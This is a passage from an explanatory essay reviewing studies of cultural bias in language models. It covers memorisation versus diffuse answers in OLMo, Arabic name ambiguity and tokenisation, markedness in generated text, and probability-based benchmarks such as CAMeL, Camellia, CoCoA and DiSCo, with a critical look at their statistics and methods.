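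Averages also hide large differences between cultures. Memorised items made up 42 percent of the food responses for Mexico and almost 30 percent for India, but only 11.5 percent for China and none for Trinidad and Tobago. A culture can appear often in the text without getting specific answers. The United States is among the cultures that appear most often in Dolma, yet nearly 96 percent of its clothing responses were diffuse and only 3 percent memorised. One likely reason is that American writers seldom call jeans "American", so the text doesn't link jeans to the United States in particular.

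### How closely the associations follow frequency

Cultures that appear in more documents tend to have more memorised items. The rank correlation between the two counts was 0.670 for food and 0.540 for clothing, where 1 means both counts put the cultures in the same order and around 0 means the counts are unrelated. For food, 97 of the 110 cultures had at least one memorised item, and the average was about 11. For clothing, only 45 had any, and the average was about two.

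Li and colleagues explain the gaps with the learnability threshold. If a Zambian garment comes up too rarely, the model forgets it between exposures and writes something more common. The explanation is plausible, but the study didn't measure how often each garment appeared during training. It also sampled only from the 50 most likely tokens at each step, so the model might have given a Zambian garment some probability, but not enough for it to appear in 300 attempts.

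Part of the correlation may also come from the method. MEMOed can classify an item as memorised only if it finds documents that name the culture, so a culture that appears in more documents has more chances to meet this condition. Even if a model had learned the same amount about every culture, MEMOed might find more memorised items for the ones that appear more often. I would therefore treat 0.670 and 0.540 as evidence that the text and the output are related, not as measures of how strongly frequency affects learning.

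The more often a diffuse item appears in Dolma, the more cultures the model writes it for (correlations of 0.551 for clothing and 0.519 for food). To compare diffuse items with memorised ones, the team divided each diffuse item's count by each memorised item's count and averaged the ratios. For almost all diffuse garments, the average was at least 1,000. A few very rare memorised items can inflate this average. If "shirt" occurs ten million times and three memorised garments occur 100,000, 10,000 and 100 times, the ratios are 100, 1,000 and 100,000, which average about 34,000.

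The model mostly borrows items from frequently documented cultures when it writes about rarely documented ones. The more documents a culture had about a topic, the more often the model used that culture's memorised items for other cultures (correlations of 0.763 for clothing and 0.716 for food). Cultures with fewer food documents received more borrowed dishes (−0.521), but there was almost no such pattern for clothing (−0.099). Weak generalisation had little or no relation to how many items the model had memorised for a culture.

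Li and colleagues repeated part of the analysis on OLMo-7B-0424, a later version trained on a newer edition of Dolma. The correlation between a culture's documents and its memorised items was 0.829 for food and 0.591 for clothing. This check covered only ten cultures, chosen from those with the most and the fewest distinct items, which tends to strengthen correlations. With ten cases, a rank correlation usually needs to be at least about 0.65 to count as statistically significant, so the clothing result is not significant.

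### When more text doesn't help

The studies so far looked at English, where more mentions generally meant better results. Naous and Xu (2025), in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, found that this pattern does not hold in Arabic. They collected 58,086 names of people, places, dishes and other things associated with Arab or Western culture, in both languages. They placed the names in short passages and asked models to pick them out. The answer was always in the passage, so the task tested whether a model could recognise a name rather than recall it.

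Llama 3.3 70B had much more trouble with some Arab names in Arabic than in English:

| Correct answers | Arab, in Arabic | Western, in Arabic | Arab, in English | Western, in English |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Places | 80.7% | 95.6% | 98.6% | 99.9% |
| Women's names | 63.4% | 77.4% | 99.9% | 99.1% |
| Sports clubs | 68.6% | 79.0% | 92.8% | 96.0% |
| Food | 84.1% | 84.7% | 95.8% | 98.2% |
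| Drinks | 82.7% | 78.2% | 99.1% | 97.7% |

Naous and Xu counted how often the names occur in the multilingual corpus mC4, because the models' own training text isn't public. The models did poorly on some names that occurred fewer than ten times, as expected from the earlier studies. But they also did poorly on names that occurred more than a million times, especially in Arabic. They did best on names that occurred roughly 1,000 to 100,000 times.

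One reason a model's associations are uneven is that many Arab names are also ordinary words. "Makloube", the name of a dish, also means "flipped" in Arabic. English has names like this too, but a capital letter usually separates Mark from "mark", and Arabic has no capitals. Western names seldom cause this problem because in Arabic they are mostly foreign words with no other meaning, although some are ambiguous, such as Yvonne, which can be spelled like "iPhone".

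To test this, the researchers took the 100 most frequent place names from each Arab country and used a dictionary to find which ones had other meanings. Models with around 70 billion parameters barely reached 70 percent accuracy on those names, while most models came close to 90 percent on the rest. Llama's accuracy was lowest, at 40 to 60 percent, in countries where many place names are also ordinary words. It was highest in the Comoros, where the names come from Comorian.

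A multilingual model can also confuse words from different languages that share the Arabic script. The name of the Moroccan town of Ouazzane is spelled like the Persian word for "weight", so the same letters appear in many texts that have nothing to do with Morocco. Accuracy was generally lower for names that were more common in languages such as Persian and Urdu. The drop was smaller for people's names, perhaps because speakers of those languages use many of them as names too.

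Tokenisation, which splits text into words or pieces of words called tokens, seems to worsen the problem. Tokenisers usually give frequent words a single token and break rarer ones into pieces. "Makloube" the dish and "makloube" meaning "flipped" so start as the same single token, and the model has to tell them apart from context alone. Models did worst on single-token names, particularly those with other meanings, and did better on names split into several tokens.

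Models with very large Arabic vocabularies, which turn more words into single tokens, also did worse than models with medium-sized vocabularies. This evidence is weaker because the models also differed in size and training. Frequent words also tend to have more meanings and to be single tokens, so the three causes are hard to separate. Training the same model with two tokenisers would be a better test.

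These results make the counts in earlier sections harder to interpret. A search for an Arabic dish can return millions of pages that aren't about food, just as a search for "Georgia" returns pages about the American state. An auditor who relied on that count would conclude that the dish was well covered and look elsewhere for the cause of the model's errors.

### Larger and newer models

The newest models in both studies date from 2024. OLMo-7B is small, and Li and colleagues say they don't know whether their conclusions hold outside the OLMo family. Naous and Xu tested models with up to 72 billion parameters. Larger models were more accurate on Arab place names, but even the largest were less accurate on names that have other meanings. Neither study shows how far the leading models of late 2026 have closed these gaps.

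Models may get better at handling rare facts, because larger models learn more from each exposure to a fact and models that can search the web depend less on what they remember. But search can also be biased against rare facts. Kandpal and colleagues found that a standard search method was somewhat worse at finding the right paragraph for them. Search also cannot help when nobody has written about a fact.

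It is less clear that a larger model would give a smaller share of diffuse answers. A model could have learned about a dozen Yemeni garments and still write "shirt", because "shirt" is the more likely continuation. Repeating MEMOed on a newer open model would help separate what a model has learned from what it writes by default, especially if researchers also asked it directly about the items it had left out. Olmo 3 would be a good candidate once somebody has indexed its corpus.

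## Comparing what models write about different nationalities

Tracing a model's output to its training documents requires a public corpus, so most auditors study the output alone. They usually use a matched-prompt design, in which they change only the nationality in a sentence, have the model continue each version many times, and compare the results. If continuations of "My neighbor is Danish" mention jeans and continuations of "My neighbor is Yemeni" mention robes, the nationality caused the difference, because nothing else in the prompt changed.

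Auditors need many samples because models choose their words partly at random. A hundred continuations are enough to reveal large differences. If 30 percent of them mention robes, the 95 percent margin of error is about nine percentage points either way. But a hundred continuations are weak evidence that a model never mentions something, because a dish that appears in 1 percent of its continuations has a 37 percent chance of not appearing in a sample of that size.

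People seldom mention a neighbour's nationality unless it matters to what they say next, so naming one in a prompt can lead a model to write about nationality. This also applies to "My neighbor is American", so comparing two nationalities is safer than comparing a named nationality with none.

### Marked and unmarked groups

In *Marked Personas*, Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023) used matched prompts to study race and gender. They started from markedness, an idea from linguistics. The plural "dogs" has an ending that the singular lacks, so linguists call the plural marked and the singular unmarked. Scholars later extended the idea to social groups. For example, American writers often mention a person's race only if the person isn't white, which makes white the unmarked default.

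The team gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." They collected 90 descriptions from each model for every combination of five racial or ethnic groups and three genders. They then used the log-odds measure explained earlier to look for words that distinguished descriptions of a group from those of white people, men or both.

The words "culture", "traditional", "proud" and "heritage" distinguished descriptions of several non-white groups from descriptions of white people, where the distinctive words included "blue", "blonde" and "freckles". "Petite" was typical of descriptions of Asian women, and "resilience" of descriptions of Black women. An automatic test of emotional tone rated none of the top words as negative, but Cheng and colleagues argue that such words can still stereotype because they reduce a group to a few admired qualities.

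They also compared the models with Americans who answered the same kind of prompt in an earlier study. The models' descriptions contained more words from a list of known stereotypes, but only flattering or neutral ones such as "tall" and "athletic", while people used a wider range. GPT-3.5 used words from the list of Black stereotypes more often for white people than for Black people. Checking against a fixed word list can therefore miss how two sets of descriptions differ.

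The method requires auditors to choose the unmarked group in advance. White and male are well-supported choices for American text, but no nationality is as obvious a default for the whole world.

### Culture-Gen's questions about a neighbour

*CULTURE-GEN* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) applied the design to 110 countries and regions. The prompts covered eight topics: food, clothing, favourite music, musical instruments, exercise, films and shows, pictures at the front door, and statues at the front door. The last two were meant to bring up animals, religious symbols and historical figures. After a short instruction to describe the neighbour's food, a typical prompt read "My neighbor is Algerian. For dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat". GPT-4, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B each continued every prompt 100 times, for a total of 264,000 continuations.

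Another version of GPT-4 then extracted the cultural items. The team discarded phrases that named nothing specific, such as "traditional Albanian music", and kept specific ones such as "songs by Vitas".

The team assigned items to cultures using the probabilities of the model that had written them. They put each item into a sentence about a neighbour, added "My neighbor is probably Algerian", and repeated this for all 110 cultures. They then turned the probabilities of these sentences into shares that add up to 1. They assigned an item to a culture if that culture's share was above average and the model had written the item for that culture.

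Suppose there were four cultures, and the invented dish sarvik had shares of 0.50 for the Keldish, 0.30 for the Morvanians, and 0.15 and 0.05 for the others. The first two shares are above the average of 0.25, so sarvik could belong to both of those cultures. With 110 cultures, the average is about 0.009, which lets one item belong to many. For Mistral, "swimming" belonged to 46 nationalities and "qi gong" to six, including Austrian. Nobody checked whether the links were true, since the aim was to record the model's associations.

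The procedure differed between models. Mistral gave high probabilities to the same few cultures regardless of the item, so the team corrected its scores using neutral sentences, such as one about eating "all kinds of food". They did not correct Llama 2's scores this way. They couldn't get the necessary probabilities from GPT-4, so they skipped the assignment step and counted every item it wrote.

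### Where "traditional" and brackets appear

Li and colleagues counted two kinds of marker. The first, a vocabulary marker, is the word "traditional" or the name of the culture. The second is a bracketed explanation, as in "harira (a rich lentil soup)", which suggests that the reader doesn't know the dish.

Mistral's output contained the fewest markers across the topics for English-speaking, Latin American and Nordic countries. It contained more for Eastern Europe, the Baltic states, the Middle East, most of Asia and the group labelled "African-Islamic". Nearly all of GPT-4's continuations about clothing for African-Islamic, Central Asian and South Asian countries contained a vocabulary marker. Brackets were most common for Central Asia, Eastern Europe and Southeast Asia, and least common for English-speaking, Western European and East Asian countries.

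The figure of nearly 100 percent includes phrases like "Ghanaian kente", which count as marked even without the word "traditional", so the share of continuations that contain that word may be much lower. The comparison with prompts that name no culture has a similar problem, because a model can't repeat a nationality that the prompt doesn't contain. Those prompts produced vocabulary markers in 10 of 100 GPT-4 continuations about food, and in at most two of 100 in every other case. The differences between regions are better evidence than either of these results.

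Li and colleagues interpret the bracketed explanations as a sign that models treat some cultures as foreign to the reader. That is plausible, but explaining harira also helps most people who read English. A fairer test would compare equally unfamiliar dishes, such as harira and a little-known Norwegian stew, or tell the model that the reader is Moroccan and check whether it still explains harira.

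### Does more text bring more variety?

If models learn more about cultures that appear often in their training text, they might also name a wider variety of items for them. Li and colleagues tested this with RedPajama, an open corpus built to imitate Llama's training text. They counted the documents that contained both a culture's name and a word related to the topic, such as "recipe". They then compared this count with the number of distinct items the model had for the culture, using Kendall's tau:

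$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs of cultures in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

If there are no ties, a tau of 0.35 means that the culture with more documents also has more items in 67.5 percent of pairs, and a tau of −0.30 means that it does in 35 percent.

| Topic | GPT-4 | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 13B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exercise | −0.18 | 0.35 | −0.29 |
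| Food | −0.02 | 0.33 | −0.09 |
| Clothing | −0.10 | 0.31 | −0.17 |
| Picture at the door | −0.15 | 0.20 | −0.24 |
| Statue at the door | −0.25 | 0.13 | −0.30 |
| Music | 0.03 | 0.10 | −0.26 |
| Instruments | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.27 |
| Films and shows | −0.32 | −0.21 | −0.18 |

The paper describes the correlations as moderate to strong for most topics and concludes that training data plays an important role. But 17 of the 24 correlations are negative, which means that in most cases cultures with more documents tended to have fewer distinct items. With 110 cultures, chance rarely produces a correlation stronger than about 0.13 in either direction. By that rough standard, 13 results are clearly negative and four or five are clearly positive. The positive ones are all for Mistral.

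Li and colleagues call the analysis a conjecture because none of the three models was trained on RedPajama. Using the wrong corpus could obscure a correlation but is less likely to reverse it, since topics that are common or rare in one web corpus tend to be so in others, as Kandpal and colleagues found for trivia. The document counts for exercise are the same for every model, yet the correlation is −0.29 for Llama 2 and 0.35 for Mistral.

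The correction to Mistral's scores may be part of the reason, as the team suggests. It can't be the whole reason, because GPT-4 had no assignment step and its results were still mostly negative.

A more basic problem is that the number of distinct items is a poor measure of knowledge. In *MAKIEval* (2025), a multilingual test of the cultural items that models mention, one model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* in 499 of 500 outputs about books in the United States, even though web text covers many other American books. A model trained on little text about Tajik cinema might invent a different title each time and score highly for variety. Vague answers lower the count, because a phrase like "traditional Tajik clothing" names no specific garment and so adds no item.

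Culture-Gen therefore doesn't support the claim that variety in output rises with frequency in the corpus. It doesn't contradict MEMOed either, since Li and colleagues counted only items they could link to documents about the culture. A model may write more traceable dishes for India than for Zambia without writing a wider variety of dishes overall.

### Output with no nationality in the prompt

Finally, Culture-Gen tested whether the models have a default culture. It removed the nationality from the prompts, collected 100 continuations per topic, and counted how many of each culture's items appeared in them. For both GPT-4 and Mistral, Western European, English-speaking and Nordic countries had the highest overlap. Overlap was generally higher for Mistral than for GPT-4.

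This fits the idea that the unnamed neighbour is Western by default, but the assignment rule links items such as guitars and swimming to dozens of cultures. A culture with mostly generic items will overlap more than one with specific items, even if the model doesn't associate the neighbour with any particular country. The prompts were also in English, and a neighbour in an English text is more likely to live in Britain than in Pakistan.

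### When is "traditional" accurate?

Calling the kimono a traditional Japanese garment is accurate and does not stereotype Japan, but the sentence in Culture-Gen is about what a neighbour is probably wearing today. If a model puts half of its Japanese neighbours in kimonos, it misrepresents how Japanese people dress. Judging the model's output requires a reference figure, such as the share of people in Japan who wear a kimono on an ordinary day.

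The Saudi thobe is a harder case because many Saudi men wear one to the office, so a model that predicts a thobe may be accurate. But calling it "traditional" can make ordinary work clothes sound like a costume, as would calling a London banker's suit traditional English dress. An auditor can check whether the model uses the word equally often for comparable things elsewhere. It also matters whether "traditional" accompanies a named item or replaces one, because "traditional Yemeni clothing" gives the reader almost no information about Yemen.

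People from the culture can help judge such cases. For *TALES* (2025), people from across India helped define seven kinds of cultural misrepresentation and marked them in 540 generated stories. They found at least one in 88 percent of the stories, according to a summary in *Which India Survives Translation?* (2026). One was enough for a story to count, so this doesn't mean that most of the text was wrong. Models often answered correctly when the researchers asked about the relevant facts directly, so missing knowledge doesn't explain most of the errors.

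People also use clichés about their own culture. *Cultural Authenticity* (van Liemt, Davani and colleagues, 2026) analysed a survey that asked residents of nine countries what was most important in their culture. One French respondent answered with the baguette, the beret and snails. The team sorted the answers into 11 categories, such as cuisine and customs, and compared them with descriptions by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The three models differed from residents' priorities in almost identical ways (correlations of about 0.97). The team attributes this to shared web data written from a tourist's perspective.

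A simpler explanation is that the models' long answers mentioned nearly every category, which gives each a share of about 9 percent. Residents' answers were much less even, with an average of 45 percent falling under architecture and physical spaces. Any model that mentions everything will therefore miss residents' priorities in the same way, whatever it learned from the web.

### Results from newer models

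Studies from 2025 and 2026 still find that models treat the United States differently from most other countries. In *InsideOut*, Wan, Chen and Chang (2025) had five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, write scripts in which a reporter interviews local people in ten countries. Another model judged whether the reporter sounded like an insider or an outsider. On average, the reporter sounded like an outsider in 11 percent of scripts set in the United States, 36 percent of those set in India, 47 percent in China and 83 percent in Papua New Guinea. "Traditional" was a top word for most of the other countries but not for the United States.

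The ten countries included no Western country besides the United States, so the results can't separate a Western default from an American one. An English-speaking reporter in Papua New Guinea could also plausibly be a foreigner. In a preliminary test, Wan and colleagues found that adding Wikipedia or Reddit pages about the culture to the prompt didn't help. Having GPT-4o repeatedly criticise and rewrite its scripts cut the average gap between the United States and the other countries from 56 to 13 points, but mainly because the American reporter now sounded like an outsider in 80 percent of scripts, up from none. The reporter in China sounded like an outsider in 94 percent, up from 43.

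The link between "traditional" and non-Western cultures is less clear in longer texts. Rettberg and Wigers (2025), in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, had GPT-4o mini write 50 stories for each of 236 countries. In most of the American stories, somebody leaves a stressful city job, returns to a small town and revives it by reconnecting people with their heritage. Stories for Norway and Ghana followed much the same plot, but many countries' stories were set in villages instead of small towns, and Norwegian heroines often met forest spirits. Tradition was a theme almost everywhere, so its presence alone doesn't show that a model has marked a culture as foreign. However, *BIASEDTALES-ML* (2026) reports that earlier work by Rooein and colleagues (2025) found that children's stories stressed traditional themes more often when the child was non-Western.

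In *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories*, Bhatt, Milbauer and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a story changes with the nationality it is written for. Five models wrote children's stories on 125 topics for 193 nationalities. A classifier trained on the stories could identify the nationality almost perfectly. The team then hid the words most closely tied to each nationality, and the classifier's accuracy fell to chance once 9 to 17 percent of the vocabulary was hidden, depending on the model. They conclude that models mostly insert names, foods and places into a shared template.

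The classifier result is weaker evidence of a common template than it seems. The team trained the classifier on complete stories, where names and places make the task easy, so training did little to teach it subtler clues. After the masking, GPT-4o mini's stories for different nationalities shared four-word sequences 83 percent as much as stories for the same nationality did, which suggests that some of those clues remained. But 83 percent is still high, and it supports the idea of a common template better than the classifier result does.

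The same study found that stereotypes among the distinctive words were offensive on average for 19 countries, mostly in Africa and West Asia. Some of these averages may depend on a single word. The ten highest for GPT-4o mini are all multiples of one third, such as 2.667, as they would be if three people had rated one word.

The most recent evidence comes from image generators, many of which use a language model to rewrite the user's request before drawing. Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, collected these rewritten requests from DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT-Image 1.5. They submitted 280 requests such as "a living room", first with no country and then for 31 pairings of language and place. They measured markedness as the distance in meaning between the rewritten versions with and without a country, with 0 meaning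 identical.

The United States had the lowest markedness in all three systems (0.21 to 0.31), followed by the United Kingdom. Finland, with requests in Finnish, had the highest, at up to 0.47, ahead of the Middle East and North Africa. Language probably explains part of this, because the baseline and the American and British requests were in English, while the others were mostly in local languages. It can't explain everything, because Germany had the third lowest markedness with requests in German.

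Urman and colleagues also point out that markedness isn't bad in itself, since a living room in Egypt should differ from one in Finland. They therefore measured whether the same few words kept appearing regardless of subject. Repetition was worst for Swiss and Nordic places, which are in rich European countries with plenty of web text. At least one of their ten most distinctive words, such as "snow", "alpine" and "chalet", appeared for 77 to 96 percent of requests, even those about politics or advertising. Results for Egypt included pyramids and those for Mexico included sombreros, but they were less repetitive.

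In other tests, models show too little difference between cultures. *Who Brought Easter Eggs to Eid?* (2026) had models adapt maths problems to different cultures. In all 21 combinations of language and model, the adapted problems had less variety in their names, foods and places than the originals. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026), every model estimated smaller differences between societies than a survey had measured. Prompting in local languages reduced the underestimate but never eliminated it. Evidently, a model can exaggerate how much the scenery differs when it writes about Finns and Egyptians, yet understate how much their views of acceptable behaviour differ.

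The newer results confirm that models mark the United States least, but they do not confirm that markedness simply divides the West from everyone else. Most of the language models in these comparisons date from 2024 or 2025. GPT-Image 1.5 used a newer one, GPT-5.4 nano, but only to rewrite image requests. Repeating Culture-Gen's short prompts on the leading models of late 2026 would show whether "traditional" is still as common, if auditors counted the word separately from the culture's name.

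## Measuring a model's preference among prepared answers

Auditors can avoid sorting through a model's free writing by preparing a list of answers in advance and measuring which ones the model favours. They either ask the model to choose or read the probability it assigns to each answer. Probabilities reveal rare answers that sampling would miss, because a dish that a model would name once in 10,000 attempts still has a measurable probability. But probabilities are mostly available for open-weight models, and neither method can find answers that aren't on the list.

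### Collecting stereotypes

To build *SeeGULL*, a list of English stereotypes, Jha, Davani and colleagues (2023) had language models generate candidates that each link a group to a trait. Models also produce pairings that only look like stereotypes, so a globally diverse pool of raters checked which ones people really hold. Bhutani, Robinson and colleagues (2024) used the same approach for other languages in *SeeGULL Multilingual*, which covers 20 languages. They argued that English lists and their translations miss stereotypes specific to other places.

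Because models generate the candidates, these lists start from what the models learned from their training text. Raters can reject a false candidate about Tajiks, but their checking doesn't add stereotypes the models never generated.

For *SHADES*, Mitchell, Al-Ali and colleagues (2025) collected 304 stereotypes from 37 regions and translated them into 16 languages. People marked where each stereotype is recognised. Each statement comes as a template, so an auditor can replace "boys" with "girls" and compare the results. Mitchell and colleagues found significant differences between models and between languages in how stereotypes are recognised and reproduced. According to *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), studies of this kind show no single pattern across languages.

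### A stereotype and its control

The probability of a stereotyped sentence means little by itself, because it depends on the sentence's length and how common its words are. Auditors therefore compare it with a control, usually the same sentence about another group. *The Missing Minimal Pair* (Stepanova, Titov and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can go wrong, using Llama 3.1 8B. The figures are average log-probabilities per token, so a number closer to zero means a more likely continuation.

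| Continuation | After "Boys" | After "Girls" | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| are good at math | −3.15 | −2.82 | −0.33 |
| are bad at math | −3.26 | −2.78 | −0.48 |

The model links girls with being good at maths in the first row and with being bad at maths in the second. This is possibly because people write more about girls and maths than about boys and maths, whatever they say about either. An auditor who checked only the first row would conclude that the model reverses the usual stereotype.

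Stepanova and colleagues fix this by subtracting the second difference from the first, which gives −0.33 − (−0.48) = +0.15. The positive result means that the model associates "good", relative to "bad", more with boys than with girls, as in the stereotype. The effect is very small, about 0.001 on the team's other measure, which runs from 0 (no link between group and trait) to 1.

The team tested nine versions of several models in English, Russian, Spanish and Chinese. For 17 to 30 percent of the SHADES stereotypes they used, a model favoured the same group for both a trait and its opposite. Scores based on a single control are therefore unreliable for individual stereotypes, and differences between languages based on them need rechecking.

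The measured strength of a stereotype also depends on its wording. Stepanova and colleagues generated up to 20 paraphrases of each stereotype, split them randomly into two halves, and ranked the stereotypes by strength separately with each half. The two rankings correlated at only about 0.6 to 0.7. With the improved scores, many models showed weaker stereotypes about people from particular regions in Russian, Spanish and Chinese than in English, while gender stereotypes hardly differed. The method requires the group to come before the trait, so it doesn't suit languages that put the verb first, such as Arabic.

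### Arab and Western items in Arabic sentences

Other probes compare cultural items instead of traits. In *Having Beer after Prayer?*, Naous, Ryan and colleagues (2023) created CAMeL, a benchmark of 20,368 items associated with Arab or Western culture, including names, dishes, drinks, clothes and places of worship. They took some from Wikidata and found others by searching Common Crawl for Arabic phrases such as "sister named", which usually come just before a name. Two native speakers sorted the results and agreed closely (Cohen's kappa of 0.93).

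The prompts came from posts on Twitter/X, with the original item replaced by a blank. In 250 of them, the post refers to Arab culture, so only an Arab item should fit. One says that the writer's Arab cooking will fix what the world spoils, and that today the writer made a certain dish. The other 378 are neutral. The bias score is the percentage of comparisons in which the model gives the Western item a higher probability:

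$$\text{bias score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{pairs in which the Western item is more probable}}{\text{all pairs of one Arab and one Western item}}$$

For prompts with an Arab cue, the score should be close to 0. On average, the 16 models scored roughly 40 to 60, about the same as on the neutral prompts. Models trained only on Arabic scored slightly lower than most multilingual ones, but still high. Adding the word "Arab" at the start of the prompt made little difference, while adding a few examples of Arab items lowered most models' scores.

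A score of 50 is what random choice would produce, though Naous and colleagues describe this result as a preference for Western items. There is stronger evidence that the cue had little effect on the models' choices. Some models may not have received the whole cue, because GPT-style models process only the text before the blank, and in some posts part of the cue comes after it.

The clothing lists also make the Western score hard to interpret. The annotators counted traditional garments such as the jellabiya as Arab, and hoodies and khakis as Western. A model that picks a hoodie for a young man in Cairo therefore counts as Western-biased on a neutral prompt, even though that choice may well be accurate.

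### Which Arabic text is most Western?

Naous and colleagues also used CAMeL to compare six Arabic corpora. For each corpus, they trained a simple model that predicts a word by counting how often it follows the previous three words, and calculated the model's bias score on the prompts with an Arab cue. Arabic Wikipedia had the highest score, followed by international news and then web pages from Common Crawl. Local news and tweets had the lowest scores.

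The researchers attribute Wikipedia's result to its many Arabic articles on Western subjects. They suggest that machine translation from languages such as English may explain the result for web pages. Developers often use Wikipedia as their example of good text when they build filters. A filter that favours Wikipedia's subjects as well as its style could make an Arabic corpus more Western.

A model that sees only three words often misses the Arab cue, so the analysis mostly measures which items tend to follow short phrases such as "today I made". This is useful for comparing corpora, but it shows only that Western items are relatively common in Wikipedia, not that Wikipedia describes Arab life badly.

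### Extending the test to Asian languages

*Camellia* (Naous, Savit and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to nine Asian languages and six cultures: Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Vietnamese, Pakistani and Indian. Native speakers spent a year collecting 19,530 items and 2,173 prompts. *Camellia* dropped the clothing category because some traditional garments, such as the Chinese hanfu, are now worn mostly on special occasions, so everyday posts about them are hard to find.

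Four models with 27 to 72 billion parameters mostly scored between 30 and 40 on prompts with a cultural cue, where the ideal is again close to 0. Scores were only slightly higher on neutral prompts. Qwen2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, did best in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Camellia suggests that it may have had more relevant training text, but nobody outside Alibaba can check this.

Auditors can also use prepared items without measuring probabilities. They put different items into the same sentence and ask the model whether the sentence is positive or negative. The answer shouldn't depend on the item. In CAMeL, nearly all models wrongly judged sentences negative more often when they contained Arab items. In Camellia, Llama and Gemma tended to link Western items with negative sentiment, and Qwen often linked Asian items with positive sentiment. So models don't consistently associate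 Western items with more positive sentiment, even if they give those items high probabilities.

### Why common items win

A high probability may only mean that an item is common. "Espresso" appears on far more web pages than "sikhye", a sweet Korean rice drink, so a model may give it a higher probability in almost any sentence. Camellia's selection of items could add to this advantage. The team kept Western authors, places and sports clubs only if Wikidata had their names in at least six of the nine languages, which favours famous ones. Korean or Pakistani items didn't have to meet this requirement.

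The number of tokens in a name also affects its score. Camellia multiplies the probabilities of a name's tokens, so each extra token can only lower the result. CAMeL averages them instead, which can favour long names. Suppose one drink has a one-token name with a probability of 5 percent, while another has a three-token name with a probability of 0.1 percent for the first token and nearly 100 percent for the other two. The model would write the first name about 50 times as often, but the second has the higher average. Because the two benchmarks score names differently and tested different models, Camellia's lower scores don't show that models handle Asian cultures better than Arab ones.

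Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CoCoA*, multiply the token probabilities and then correct for how common an item is. From the item's log-probability in a context, they subtract its log-probability with no context at all:

$$s(e \mid c) = \log P(e \mid c) - \log P(e)$$

Here $e$ is the item and $c$ is the context. Like the PMI described earlier, the score measures how much the context raises the model's probability for the item. The two contexts below come from the paper, but the probabilities are invented.

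| | Espresso | Sikhye |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No context | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| After "A representative Korean dessert drink" | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Increase over no context | 100 times | 5,000 times |
| After "Alone at home, drinking" | 1 in 500 | 1 in 50,000 |
| Increase over no context | 200 times | 200 times |

On raw probability, espresso scores higher than sikhye in both contexts, which makes the model look Western-biased and insensitive to the cue. After the correction, sikhye scores higher in the Korean context, by 8.5 to 4.6 in natural logarithms, and the two tie in the neutral one. The corrected scores show that the model responds to the word "Korean" as it should.

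But the person who asked for a Korean dessert drink would still get espresso twice as often as sikhye. The corrected score measures whether the cue changed the model's preferences, while the raw score is closer to what a user would see. An auditor needs both, and a model can do well on one and badly on the other.

Real models respond much less to the cue than this invented one. Across Arabic and the nine Asian languages, Llama 3.1 8B had a corrected bias score of 36.4 with a cue and 43.4 without. The cue made almost no difference for Gemma 3 12B, which scored 47.4 with it and 47.5 without. Item frequency therefore can't fully explain why models neglect cultural cues. Without a cue, both models scored slightly below 50, which means they slightly favored local items over Western ones.

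Lee and colleagues then trained small add-ons to four models, rewarding them for preferring local items when there was a cue and for treating both kinds equally when there wasn't. On items and prompts held back from training, the average score with a cue fell from 43 to 24. Telling a model that it had a Korean or Arab background had almost no effect.

The improvement is weak evidence that the models learned more about local cultures, because a model can raise its score by learning to rule out Western items without learning any more local ones. When Llama was given a cue, the training made Western items nearly 1,000 times less likely on average, but made local ones only about 1.2 times more likely. Lee and colleagues treat this as the intended result, since espresso is a wrong answer to a request for a Korean drink.

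### Choosing between twelve cultures

In *DiSCo*, Arora, Saraogi and colleagues (2026) compare 12 countries and regions with one another instead of comparing each with the West. They rewrote 304 questions about food, family and leisure so that none mentions a country. Each question has four answers, each normal in a different place, so none is wrong. Six models picked one answer per question. The team rotated the order of the options because models can favour a position on the list.

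For each culture, the team divided how often models picked its answer by how often that answer was available, then scaled the results to sum to 1 across all 12 cultures. If models had no preference, each culture would score 0.083. The United Kingdom scored 0.182 and the United States 0.170, while Ethiopia and Northern Nigeria each scored 0.030. Since models pick one of four answers each time, these scores mean that they chose the British answer roughly 55 percent of the times it was available and the Ethiopian one about 9 percent.

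When the prompt included the user's location and a request for a familiar local choice, each model picked the matching answer in 50 to 66 percent of cases. Arora and colleagues conclude that such prompts make inequality worse, because their measure of the gap between four favoured cultures and three neglected ones rose for every model, from an average of about 0.11 to 0.17.

That comparison appears to mix two units. The first figure is a difference between shares that add up to 1. The second matches the difference in how often models followed the instruction, which was 48 percent of the time for Ethiopia, Northern Nigeria and Assam and about 64 percent for the other nine. As a percentage of the times each answer was available, the default gap was about 30 percentage points, so naming the location probably narrowed it. The models still served some users much worse than others, choosing the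 Northern Nigerian answer only 41 percent of the time when the prompt asked for it.

In another test, Arora and colleagues added a one-line fact about every answer, and the models' choices barely changed. The researchers take this as a sign that the preferences are deeply entrenched. However, a prompt that supports all four answers equally is unlikely to change a model's choice.

### Is an equal share the right target?

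Equal shares are hard to defend as a general standard, though they are easy to calculate. DiSCo gives Greece the same target as China, which has more than a hundred times as many people, and counts West Java separately from Indonesia, which contains it. As with web text, the choice of reference share can change whether a place appears overrepresented or underrepresented. If targets followed population, China would get more than half of the total, and the American target would rise from 8 percent to about 13. If they followed the number of English speakers, which is reasonable for questions in English, the United States would get more than half, and its actual share of 17 percent would look far too low.

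None of these targets is right for every use. A travel site that suggests breakfasts from around the world might want roughly equal shares. If someone in Leeds asks what to cook tonight, a model that picked equally from 12 cultures would usually fail to suggest what people there eat.

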